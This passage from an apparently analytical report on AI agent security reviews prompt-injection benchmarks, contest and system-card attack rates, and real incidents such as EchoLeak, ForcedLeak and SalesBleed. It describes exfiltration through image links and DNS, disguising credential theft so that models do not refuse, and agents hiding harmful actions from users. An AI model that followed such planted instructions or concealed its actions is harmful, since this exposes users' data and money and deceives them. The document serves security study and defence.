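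It is often unclear which part of a harness causes such differences, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) traced one case to a specific fault. A harness that split questions into smaller tasks usually lost the multiple-choice options, and measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points on average. The tests covered bias, truthfulness and similar qualities and used no business tools, but an invoice agent could lose part of a company's payment rules in the same way.

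### The route an attack takes

A company also decides what its agent reads. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses in July 2026 on 328 office tasks with planted attacks. The agents did something unsafe in 68% of the 6,560 runs and still completed the user's task in 97% of those unsafe runs, so a completed task was not evidence that the run had been safe.

The attacks arrived by six routes. Success rates ranged from 62% through an MCP service to 92% through the agent's stored memory, excluding inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have encountered the attack. These averages cover different tasks and attacks, so Zhou and colleagues also compared 66 cases in 32 groups. Within each group, the task, the attacker's technique and the intended harm were the same, and only the route differed. They report an average gap of 40.6 percentage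 points between routes.

Each group had one case per route, and each agent ran each case once, so every individual gap is either 0 or 100 points. The figure therefore means that in about 41% of comparisons, an agent was unsafe by one route and not by another. Some of those outcomes might have changed on another run, but there is no way to tell how many without repeated runs.

Combining all 20 pairings of model and harness gives a steadier comparison. In three of the matched groups, attacks succeeded 97% of the time when the text was in the agent's memory and 62% when it was on a web page. This suggests that memory deserves particular care, but the three groups come from only two tasks.

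### Planning before acting

An agent can choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, or write a complete plan first. Planning first should offer some protection, because the agent decides what to do before it reads any text from an attacker. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data. They ran 500 attack cases for each model with each approach.

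| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

Planning first made three of the four models safer. DeepSeek-V3 was the safest when working step by step and the least safe when planning first. Even the best result was far too poor to rely on. The plan guided the agent, but the agent could still depart from it after reading the attacker's text.

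### Differences between deployments and between models

To test whether deployment matters more than the model, studies must vary both. Several of the studies above do. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) also compares 18 recent models in five harnesses on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety.

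The table shows the gap between the best and worst results, in percentage points. The third column gives the median gap across deployments of the same model, and the fourth gives the median gap across models in the same deployment.

| Study | What changed in the deployment | Gap between deployments of one model | Gap between models in one deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMSKILLRISK*, three models, image attacks | Two harnesses | 15 | 33 |
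| Zhou and colleagues, five models | Four harnesses | 6 | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues, four models | Step by step or plan first | 14 | 13 |
| Li and colleagues, 12 models | Wording of the target | 6 | 63 |
| Koc and colleagues, 18 models | Five harnesses | 8 | 48 |
| Koc and colleagues, top five models | Five harnesses | 10 | 8 |

In most of these comparisons, the choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of deployment. Comparing more models than deployments exaggerates this somewhat. Even if both vary equally, the gap between the best and worst of 12 models will tend to be about three times as wide as the gap between two deployments. In the results from Li and colleagues, however, the gap between models is ten times as wide.

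Gringras also found that the model affected safety more than the harness did on average. Across 60,112 scored answers, the model accounted for 1.5% of the variation in safety, the harness for 0.5%, and the choice of safety test for 15.1%. But changing the harness moved DeepSeek V3.2's score on one test by as much as 47.5 percentage points.

Once a company has narrowed its choice to the leading models, the harness may matter about as much as the model. The results for the top five models in the table suggest this. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also found that the harness had more effect on the safety of stronger coding models, while weaker models were vulnerable in every harness. The figures from Koc and colleagues need some caution, because an agent could fail a task without doing anything unsafe. In the restaurant task, 518 of 846 attempts failed only because the agent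 did not name the files it had used.

Voroshilov's gap of 60 percentage points, from 27% of runs to 87%, is much larger than any deployment gap in the table. But it comes from one model in one simulated firm, and it compares an agent that had the rules with one that did not. The other studies mostly compare well-developed harnesses, and swapping Codex for Claude Code is a smaller change than removing an agent's ability to email strangers. None of those studies was designed to vary what the agent was permitted to do.

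The evidence therefore does not support the general claim that deployment practice matters more than the model. The evidence on the choice of harness mostly suggests that the model matters more. The claim could still be right for written purposes and enforced permissions, but these studies don't compare their effects across several models. Running the asset manager experiment on a dozen current models, with both sets of instructions and with each control separately, would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

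## Tests of how often attackers can take over an agent

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. A tester who pastes the same crude instruction into every email will usually report a lower rate than one who studies the agent and rewrites the instruction until it works. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 79%.

### How an attack test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated workplaces where researchers can attack an agent without hurting anyone: an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. Many later studies use these workplaces or copy their design.

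1. The user gives the agent a task, such as paying the bill in a particular file.
2. The tester plants an instruction in something an outsider could have written, such as the bill itself. The instruction serves the attacker's goal, for example sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
3. The agent works on the user's task with the bank's 11 tools and reads the planted text along the way.
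4. Ordinary program code then inspects the bank's records to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent money to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not use another language model to judge the outcome, because an instruction that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four workplaces together have 629.

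The attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the attacker's goal is met. The researchers also measure how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, because an incapable agent is hard to misuse. In 2024 the more capable models were easier to attack, partly because the weaker ones often tried to follow the attacker's instruction but failed. The simple attacks of the time succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

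How researchers count successful attacks can change the reported rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with AgentDojo tasks in which an attack succeeded only if the agent also finished the user's task. The paper's main results include every attack that met the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent finished the task. Including attacks that left the task unfinished gives a higher rate, but a user would be more likely to notice them.

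### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed test runs the same planted instructions against every agent. It takes few resources and treats all agents alike, but a developer can train a model to resist those instructions without making it much safer against others. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. An adaptive attacker changes the instruction based on how the agent responds.

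Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested two ways of automating this process on 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks. One method needs access to the model's internals and adjusts the planted text piece by piece, often producing gibberish. The other needs no such access and uses a second language model to write an instruction, check the agent's response and try again. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the second method succeeded 45.2% of the time and the first 24.1%.

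GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The second method succeeded in about 5% of attempts on it, and in 30% of cases within four attempts. These two figures must be based on different counts, because four attempts at 5% each could succeed in at most 20% of cases. Instructions tuned on the small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker would have had to practise on GPT-5 itself.

An attacker's average success rate also depends heavily on which scenarios the testers choose. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest between attacking and defending programs. The organisers first ran their own attacker against their own defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios, using the same small open model for both. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never won.

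### The 2025 competition

Public competitions bring in human attackers and give them a reason to keep trying. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents. The sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and several model developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

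Each scenario gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, a shopping assistant was told its user was 14, and contestants tried to make it buy a gun. Contestants could use direct or indirect prompt injection. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts settled appeals.

| What the contestant made the agent do | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
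| Pursue a forbidden objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Across both kinds of attack, contestants succeeded in 12.7% of sessions. They could make several attempts in one session, and the success rate per attempt was only 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The two rates imply about four attempts per session.

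For prohibited actions, indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones, which is a concern for businesses whose agents read email from strangers. Contestants chose how to attack each scenario, so some of the gap may reflect which scenarios they attacked indirectly. But OpenAI's tests of a much newer model, GPT-5.6, showed a similar pattern, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

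The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios when given ten. Because the test reused attacks that had already worked, it measures how vulnerable models are once effective attacks are circulating, but gives little evidence of how hard it is to invent a new one.

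More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. Developers had to work specifically on resistance to attacks rather than rely on general progress.

### Attacks that the user does not notice

A later Gray Swan contest also required attackers to hide the attack from the user, which makes it more dangerous. The agent had to do what the attacker wanted and then give the user a final message that revealed nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

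In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final message concealed it.

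After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Opus in 13.

The concealment rule lowers these rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the rule's conditions in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus met the conditions in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its reported 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. The higher rates, which count every harmful action, are more relevant to a company that would lose as much from an obvious theft as from a hidden one.

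Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8%), followed by computer-using agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Gemini and Opus, however, were most vulnerable when operating a computer. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in that setting, nearly twice the rate when it called tools.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, so an attacker who can beat Opus can probably beat the rest. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus, which suggests that practising on an easy target teaches an attacker little about a hard one. One contestant used a single template, which presented the situation as a simulation, to write 63 successful attacks that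 beat nine models across 21 scenarios.

In the reruns, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since held new rounds of the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### The rates that developers publish

Model developers now include attack rates in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The news site VentureBeat covered Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, which also includes a figure for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September.

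| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
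| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks from Gray Swan contests | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks from Gray Swan contests, with safeguards | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |

No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but more than one in six succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. The coding result is therefore no guide to the risk for a company that wants an agent to fill in forms on other firms' websites.

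Comparing results from different cards can be misleading. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher rate of successful attacks in coding, 2.09% against 0%. It may be easier to attack, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker by then. Comparisons within a card are more reliable because the developer usually runs both models through the same test. Even so, Fable 5 looks about five times as resistant as Opus 4.8 in the coding tests, while Anthropic describes Mythos 5, a version of the same model, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across its tests of attacks on agents. Mythos 5 did have the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark.

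A buyer also can't interpret a headline success rate without knowing whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 is very hard to attack successfully.

OpenAI reports an even lower rate from its own tests. Indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77%, and direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time. But OpenAI generates these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models to resist attacks, so the models should do well on them.

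Gray Swan's attacks are a better check because people outside OpenAI invented them. Their success rate against Astra was 8.5% within 15 attempts, less than a third of their rate against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,810 attacks came from contests held earlier in 2026, so they too were already known, and no attacker could adapt them to Astra.

All of these models now have successors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same month. The figures for Opus 4.6 are ten months old and probably overstate how easy it is to attack the best models today, but they still help show what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

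### What 200 attempts add

If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the formula for repeated exposure would give a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts, and practically 100% long before 200. In Anthropic's test, the measured rate of at least one success was only 78.6% after 200 attempts.

Differences in difficulty between scenarios would explain this, and they probably also explain the Opus 4.5 results that Narisetty and colleagues cite. Suppose attacks never succeed in 21.4% of the scenarios, and each attempt in the others succeeds 22.6% of the time. The average success rate for a first attempt is then 17.8%, and with repeated attempts the share of scenarios with at least one success levels off at 78.6%. In practice, the scenarios probably range from very easy to almost impossible.

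The risk varies between companies, so neither 17.8% nor 78.6% applies to all of them. The first competent attack may take over one company's agent, while another company's agent with the same model resists hundreds because its tasks or the attacker's goals are different. A company can't work out its own risk from the average, so it has to test its own agent on its own tasks.

The number of attempts also depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who can send a company unlimited emails and see how the agent replies is closer to the 200-attempt case. If a forged invoice has to get past a purchasing clerk first, the attacker may have only one or two chances before the clerk becomes suspicious.

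### Goals that resemble the user's task

Most tests also fix the attacker's goal in advance, and some goals are easier to reach than others. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone a security code. A model may refuse such a request because it looks out of place, even if the model is no better at recognising instructions from strangers.

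Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested attacks whose goals stay close to what the user asked for. In their example, a user wants a public workshop announcement written from planning notes. A conventional attack tells the assistant to abandon the announcement and print "HACKED". A near-target attack tells it to write the announcement but move the start time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., or add the organiser's private phone number.

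The researchers used a language model to generate such goals from correct answers, had people check that the changes were wrong or harmful, and planted the instructions in the material that the models read. They tested seven models, allowing three attempts in each case, and compared the results with those for an ordinary set of fixed goals. They did not count errors that a model also made without an attack.

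Near-target attacks succeeded more often than attacks with ordinary goals against every model, in language tasks such as answering questions and in agent tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark. On the language tasks, the success rate rose by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when the goal was a wrong answer and by 1.7 to 17.3 points when it was a harmful one. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, the rate was 3.2% for ordinary goals, 36.7% for wrong answers and 18.4% for harmful ones.

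Gong and colleagues fixed all the attacks before testing, so an attacker who adjusted the wording for each model might succeed even more often. However, the program that wrote the attacks had the user's request and a correct answer to work from. Real attackers seldom have both, but they may not need them against an invoice agent. Any supplier can guess that the agent will copy the bank details from the invoice into a draft, and changing one account number leaves the rest of the draft correct.

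A wrong starting time is less serious than a stolen database, so a near-target rate of 36.7% isn't directly comparable with a 3.2% chance of losing customer records. The study still shows that a low score on one set of goals is weak evidence about others. The models' ranking also changed with the type of goal, so a buyer who picked the most resistant model on one test might have picked a different one on another. This criticism applies less to the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, because its harmful actions were already related to what the agent was doing.

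### Attacks through a tool update

Some attacks change a tool's code rather than mislead the model. A company may check an outside tool's code before connecting the tool to its agent, but the publisher can change that code later. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an approved tool receives a malicious update.

The updated tool keeps its name and description and still does its job, but at the same time it carries out an unauthorised operation, such as reading a file of credentials, changing a local file or calling an outside service. The model receives a normal request and a normal result, so no amount of training can help it resist the attack.

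The researchers tried this in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with made-up credentials. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the agents still completed 95.9% of the legitimate tasks. All seven frameworks let updated code keep the permissions the user had granted to the original. Some ask the user to confirm each tool call, but this only allows the tool to run and does not check its updated code.

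Kan and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls updates to a tool the company has approved, so their 97.6% should not be compared with the 0.21% as a measure of how easily an outsider can take over an agent. Once malicious code is running with the right permissions, a high success rate is unsurprising. Gaining control of the updates can take a lot of work. In the XZ Utils case, which came to light in 2024, someone spent about two years earning a software project's trust before inserting a backdoor into a widely used Linux component.

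Ordinary software has the same weakness, as the XZ case shows. Agents add a large supply of new tools from little-known publishers, often with access to a company's files and accounts. Kan and colleagues cite an index of more than 177,000 community tools for MCP alone. Choosing a model with a low prompt-injection rate does not protect a company against this route of attack.

### Whether a near-zero rate is low enough

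Optimists can point to the rapid fall in the success rate of known attacks. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less than a third as often against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as against its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes Astra's resistance to direct attacks as saturated, meaning that its test can hardly show any further improvement. It has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. Most contestants also failed, even though they had advantages that few criminals have. If success rates keep falling, successful attacks may become rare and expensive enough for companies to treat them like other kinds of fraud.

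In December 2025 OpenAI warned that prompt injection was a persistent threat unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The warning came before Astra, but OpenAI has not declared the problem solved since. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, argue that even low rates of successful attack are a meaningful risk when an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

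Few of the thousands of inputs an agent reads are likely to be attacks, however. If an agent reads 5,000 outside documents a day and one in 10,000 contains a serious attack, it faces about 180 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.21%, one attack succeeds every two or three years on average. Many companies could accept that risk if a successful attack cost them a few thousand dollars. But 1,000 such companies would together suffer about 380 successful attacks a year, so a model developer or an insurer could reasonably be more worried than any one customer.

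This calculation understates the risk because it treats every attack as equally likely to work, when an attacker can reuse an instruction that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. Contestants' attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but attacks already proven against it succeeded at least 50% of the time. The low average mainly reflects how many attempts an attacker needs to find an attack that works.

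Searching for attacks takes little effort if a program can do it, and one that works can be worth a great deal if many companies run the same model. Developers can respond by training their models on known attacks, and Gray Swan gives each laboratory the attacks that beat its own models. Criminals don't share their attacks, so developers usually learn of one only after someone discovers it in use.

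The pessimists therefore have the better argument about agents that can do serious or irreversible damage. A company should assume that an attack on such an agent will eventually succeed, and limit what the agent can do. For other agents, the optimists are right that falling attack success rates matter. An agent that sorts incoming mail and can do little harm does not need a perfect model, and at some point further testing costs more than the remaining attacks.

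### Contestants and criminals

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because the contest gave contestants more help than real attackers usually get. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their instruction, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and saw immediately whether they had succeeded. A real attacker usually can't see what the user asked for, which tools the agent has or how it responded to the instruction.

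But a good attacker could succeed more often than the average contestant did. The average includes the failures of beginners, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Contestants could also plant only one piece of text and couldn't continue the attack over several exchanges. A criminal could spread an attack over weeks, corrupt the agent's memory first, or combine an email with a phone call to an employee.

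Contestants also had less to gain than many criminals would. In both contests the prize money came to only about $86 per participant, whereas someone who expects to steal $50,000 has reason to keep trying for much longer. A criminal can also look for the company with the weakest controls, while contestants had to attack the scenarios they were given. But contestants risked nothing by failing, while a criminal's repeated failures may alert the company or lead a model provider to close the criminal's account.

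None of these tests measures how many criminals are trying, which companies they choose or how much they steal. The tests also leave out what happens after the agent acts. In AgentDojo, the attack counts as successful once the simulated bank records the transfer, but a real bank might hold the payment, or an accountant might notice it later.

A newer competition covers more of the deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty for indirect attacks on the agent harnesses that customers use, and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Contestants only have to report a successful attack to collect a prize, so the bounty doesn't test whether a thief could also move the money without anyone stopping the payment.

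## Reported attacks on agent products in use

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider could steal data through commercial agents, including products from Microsoft and Salesforce, by planting instructions in text that the agent would read. Criminals have also attacked people who use agents. In the best-documented cases, they instead put malicious code into software that people install as agents or for use with them.

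### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that starts with an email to an employee. The email sits in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves it along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then lead Copilot to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

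The researchers found a gap in each of the three safeguards Microsoft had in place. A classifier checked for planted instructions but missed ones worded as an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other pages on request. The data could get out even though Copilot had no tool for sending email.

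Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but their timeline records no attacks outside the researchers' tests. A victim would probably not have noticed an attack, because the leak looked like a broken image and the email told Copilot not to mention it. Microsoft could check more easily because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

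Microsoft rated the severity of the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10 and NIST rated it 7.5, according to the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Microsoft assumed an attack could affect other systems and alter some data, while NIST counted only the disclosure of information.

Without access to the mailbox and files, the model could have leaked only what was already in the conversation. The theft would have failed if the model had ignored the planted instructions or if the browser rule had not made an exception for Teams.

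### A web form in Salesforce

Salesforce's Agentforce agents work with customer records, including enquiries that strangers submit through a form on a company's website. In July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw in Agentforce called ForcedLeak. A stranger could type instructions into the form, and when an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent would put other people's email addresses into the web address of an image.

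Salesforce also allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of them had expired. According to Willison, the researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce had released patches by 8 September, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. The company secured the expired domain and added Trusted URLs, a feature that stops agents from producing links to unapproved addresses. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak.

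A year later Zenity Labs got data out again, starting from the same form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that this second attack, SalesBleed, evaded Trusted URLs by hiding data in DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Zenity requested only company names and deal sizes in its test, but the agent's query tool could typically reach accounts and contacts too. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, adds that an attacker could also have the agent post phishing messages in Slack. Zenity told Salesforce about the attack in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

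In April 2026, between these two discoveries, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had found a way to steal data through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce's fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed blocked the routes used to send data out, but attackers' text can still reach the agent. This is understandable, because a sales agent that cannot read new enquiries is of little use, but it means Salesforce has to block every route by which data could leave.

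A more resistant model would have made both attacks harder but might not have prevented them, because anyone can fill in a public form as often as they like. In August 2025, Salesforce also made its service agents ask for confirmation more often before acting, according to its *Security Advisories*. Asking for confirmation helps against unwanted changes but does little if the data escapes when the agent displays its answer.

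Blocking every route for sending data out would still not stop an attacker who wants to deceive the user. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions for the bank's assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

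### Coding agents connected to other services

Many companies automatically turn customer emails received through Zendesk, a support service, into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. A developer can use MCP to connect Jira to a coding agent such as Cursor and ask the agent to deal with a ticket. In 2025, Zenity Labs showed that a malicious support email could lead Cursor to search the company's code for an access credential and send it to an outside website.

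Models such as Claude often refuse explicit requests to steal credentials, so the researchers described the credential in harmless-sounding terms. Willison notes that the attack worked at least sometimes. A more resistant model might have recognised the disguise, but denying the model access to the code would have kept the credential out of its reach.

The flaw is hard to attribute to any one product. Zendesk forwarded an email, Jira stored it, and Cursor read the ticket as the developer had asked. Cursor called the problem "a known issue" and advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to connect only those with trusted content. Willison considers this advice hard to follow because an attacker has so many ways to slip text into a company's systems.

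The security company General Analysis described a similar attack that a permission setting could have stopped. Cursor had access to a database hosted by Supabase, through an account that bypassed the usual limits on who can see which records. A customer's message could lead the agent to copy secret tokens into that customer's support ticket, where the customer could read them. Supabase recommends connecting agents in read-only mode, which would let the agent read the tokens but not write them into the ticket, even if a message misled the model.

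### Malicious tools and packages

In September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two software packages from MemTensor, which makes a memory system for agents. One was a plug-in for the OpenClaw agent harness. Both packages installed programs that steal developers' passwords, access keys and other secrets, according to Zanki's *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that the attackers obtained MemTensor's publishing credentials through its automated release process.

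The plug-in launched the malware when the agent's software started or when the agent consulted its memory, and also passed the user's prompt to the malware. The other package launched the malware as soon as any program loaded it, so a developer could lose the same keys without running an agent. This was largely ordinary credential theft, although an agent's computer may hold keys to many systems. Even after the malicious versions are removed, thieves can use stolen keys until the owner replaces them.

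Another campaign depended more on the agent itself. *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (Cornelißen, 2026) covers an October report from Elastic Security Labs about "Apex", a fake business accelerator that offered crypto start-ups free AI credits and a coding agent. The agent was a copy of a real one, with 1,351 of its 1,363 files unchanged. It secretly sent every model request to the attackers' server, so they received the prompts, the files the agent read and the results of its tool calls. In Elastic's test, the attackers got the contents of a local file after the agent read it once.

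A server in that position could also reply with its own tool calls. The harness would normally run them because it cannot independently check which model produced them. The attackers would then control the agent without misleading any model. The packages also carried more conventional malware for Windows and Mac computers, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026).

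In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The servers supposedly let agents such as Claude and Cursor check a user's points on two crypto exchanges. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) explains that each server installed malware as soon as the agent started it. One malicious program tampered with the clipboard, which people use to copy wallet addresses before sending money. Approval prompts gave no protection because the malware ran before the agent called any tool.

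The clipboard program's 23 wallets have received about $49,900 since February. The group had 36 active repositories, so some of that money may have come from people who never used an agent. The figure doesn't include anything the thieves gained from other stolen data.

Some attackers wait until people trust a tool before making it malicious, much as Kan and colleagues did in their laboratory study of tool updates. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied legitimate skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, because some people will have downloaded a skill before it became malicious and never updated it.

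### Whether a better model would have helped

| Case | Attacker's way in | What the attacker could reach | What failed | Known harm | Would a more resistant model have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | Emails, files and chat history | Instruction and link filters, image rule | None | Yes |
| Agentforce, 2025 and 2026 | A public web form | Customer records | Limits on outgoing data | None known | Yes, but attackers could keep trying |
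| Cursor with Jira, 2025 | A support email | Credentials in the company's code | No barrier between the ticket and the web | None known | Yes, if it saw through the disguise |
| MemTensor, 2026 | A malicious update | Developers' credentials | Security of the release process | Not established | No |
| Apex, 2026 | A fake coding agent | Prompts, files and tool results | Checks before installation | Not established | No |
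| Fake MCP servers, 2026 | A fake tool | Stored data and crypto payments | Checks before installation | About $49,900 | No |

Without tools or connected data, the same model could not have caused the main harm in any of these cases. This is partly because the cases are all attacks on agents or their software, and so they cannot show how much harm chatbots cause. They are more informative about the value of a resistant model, which could have helped in all the researchers' demonstrations but in none of the criminal attacks.

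Microsoft and Salesforce concentrated on blocking the routes by which data could leave, probably because a company can test whether it has closed a particular route but can't show that a model will resist every future malicious instruction.

Researchers also find flaws that don't involve misleading the model. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser, accepted forged clicks from other browser extensions. A malicious extension could use them to start built-in tasks that read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity by default and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode. The two settings differed only in the agent's autonomy.

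### How flaws become public

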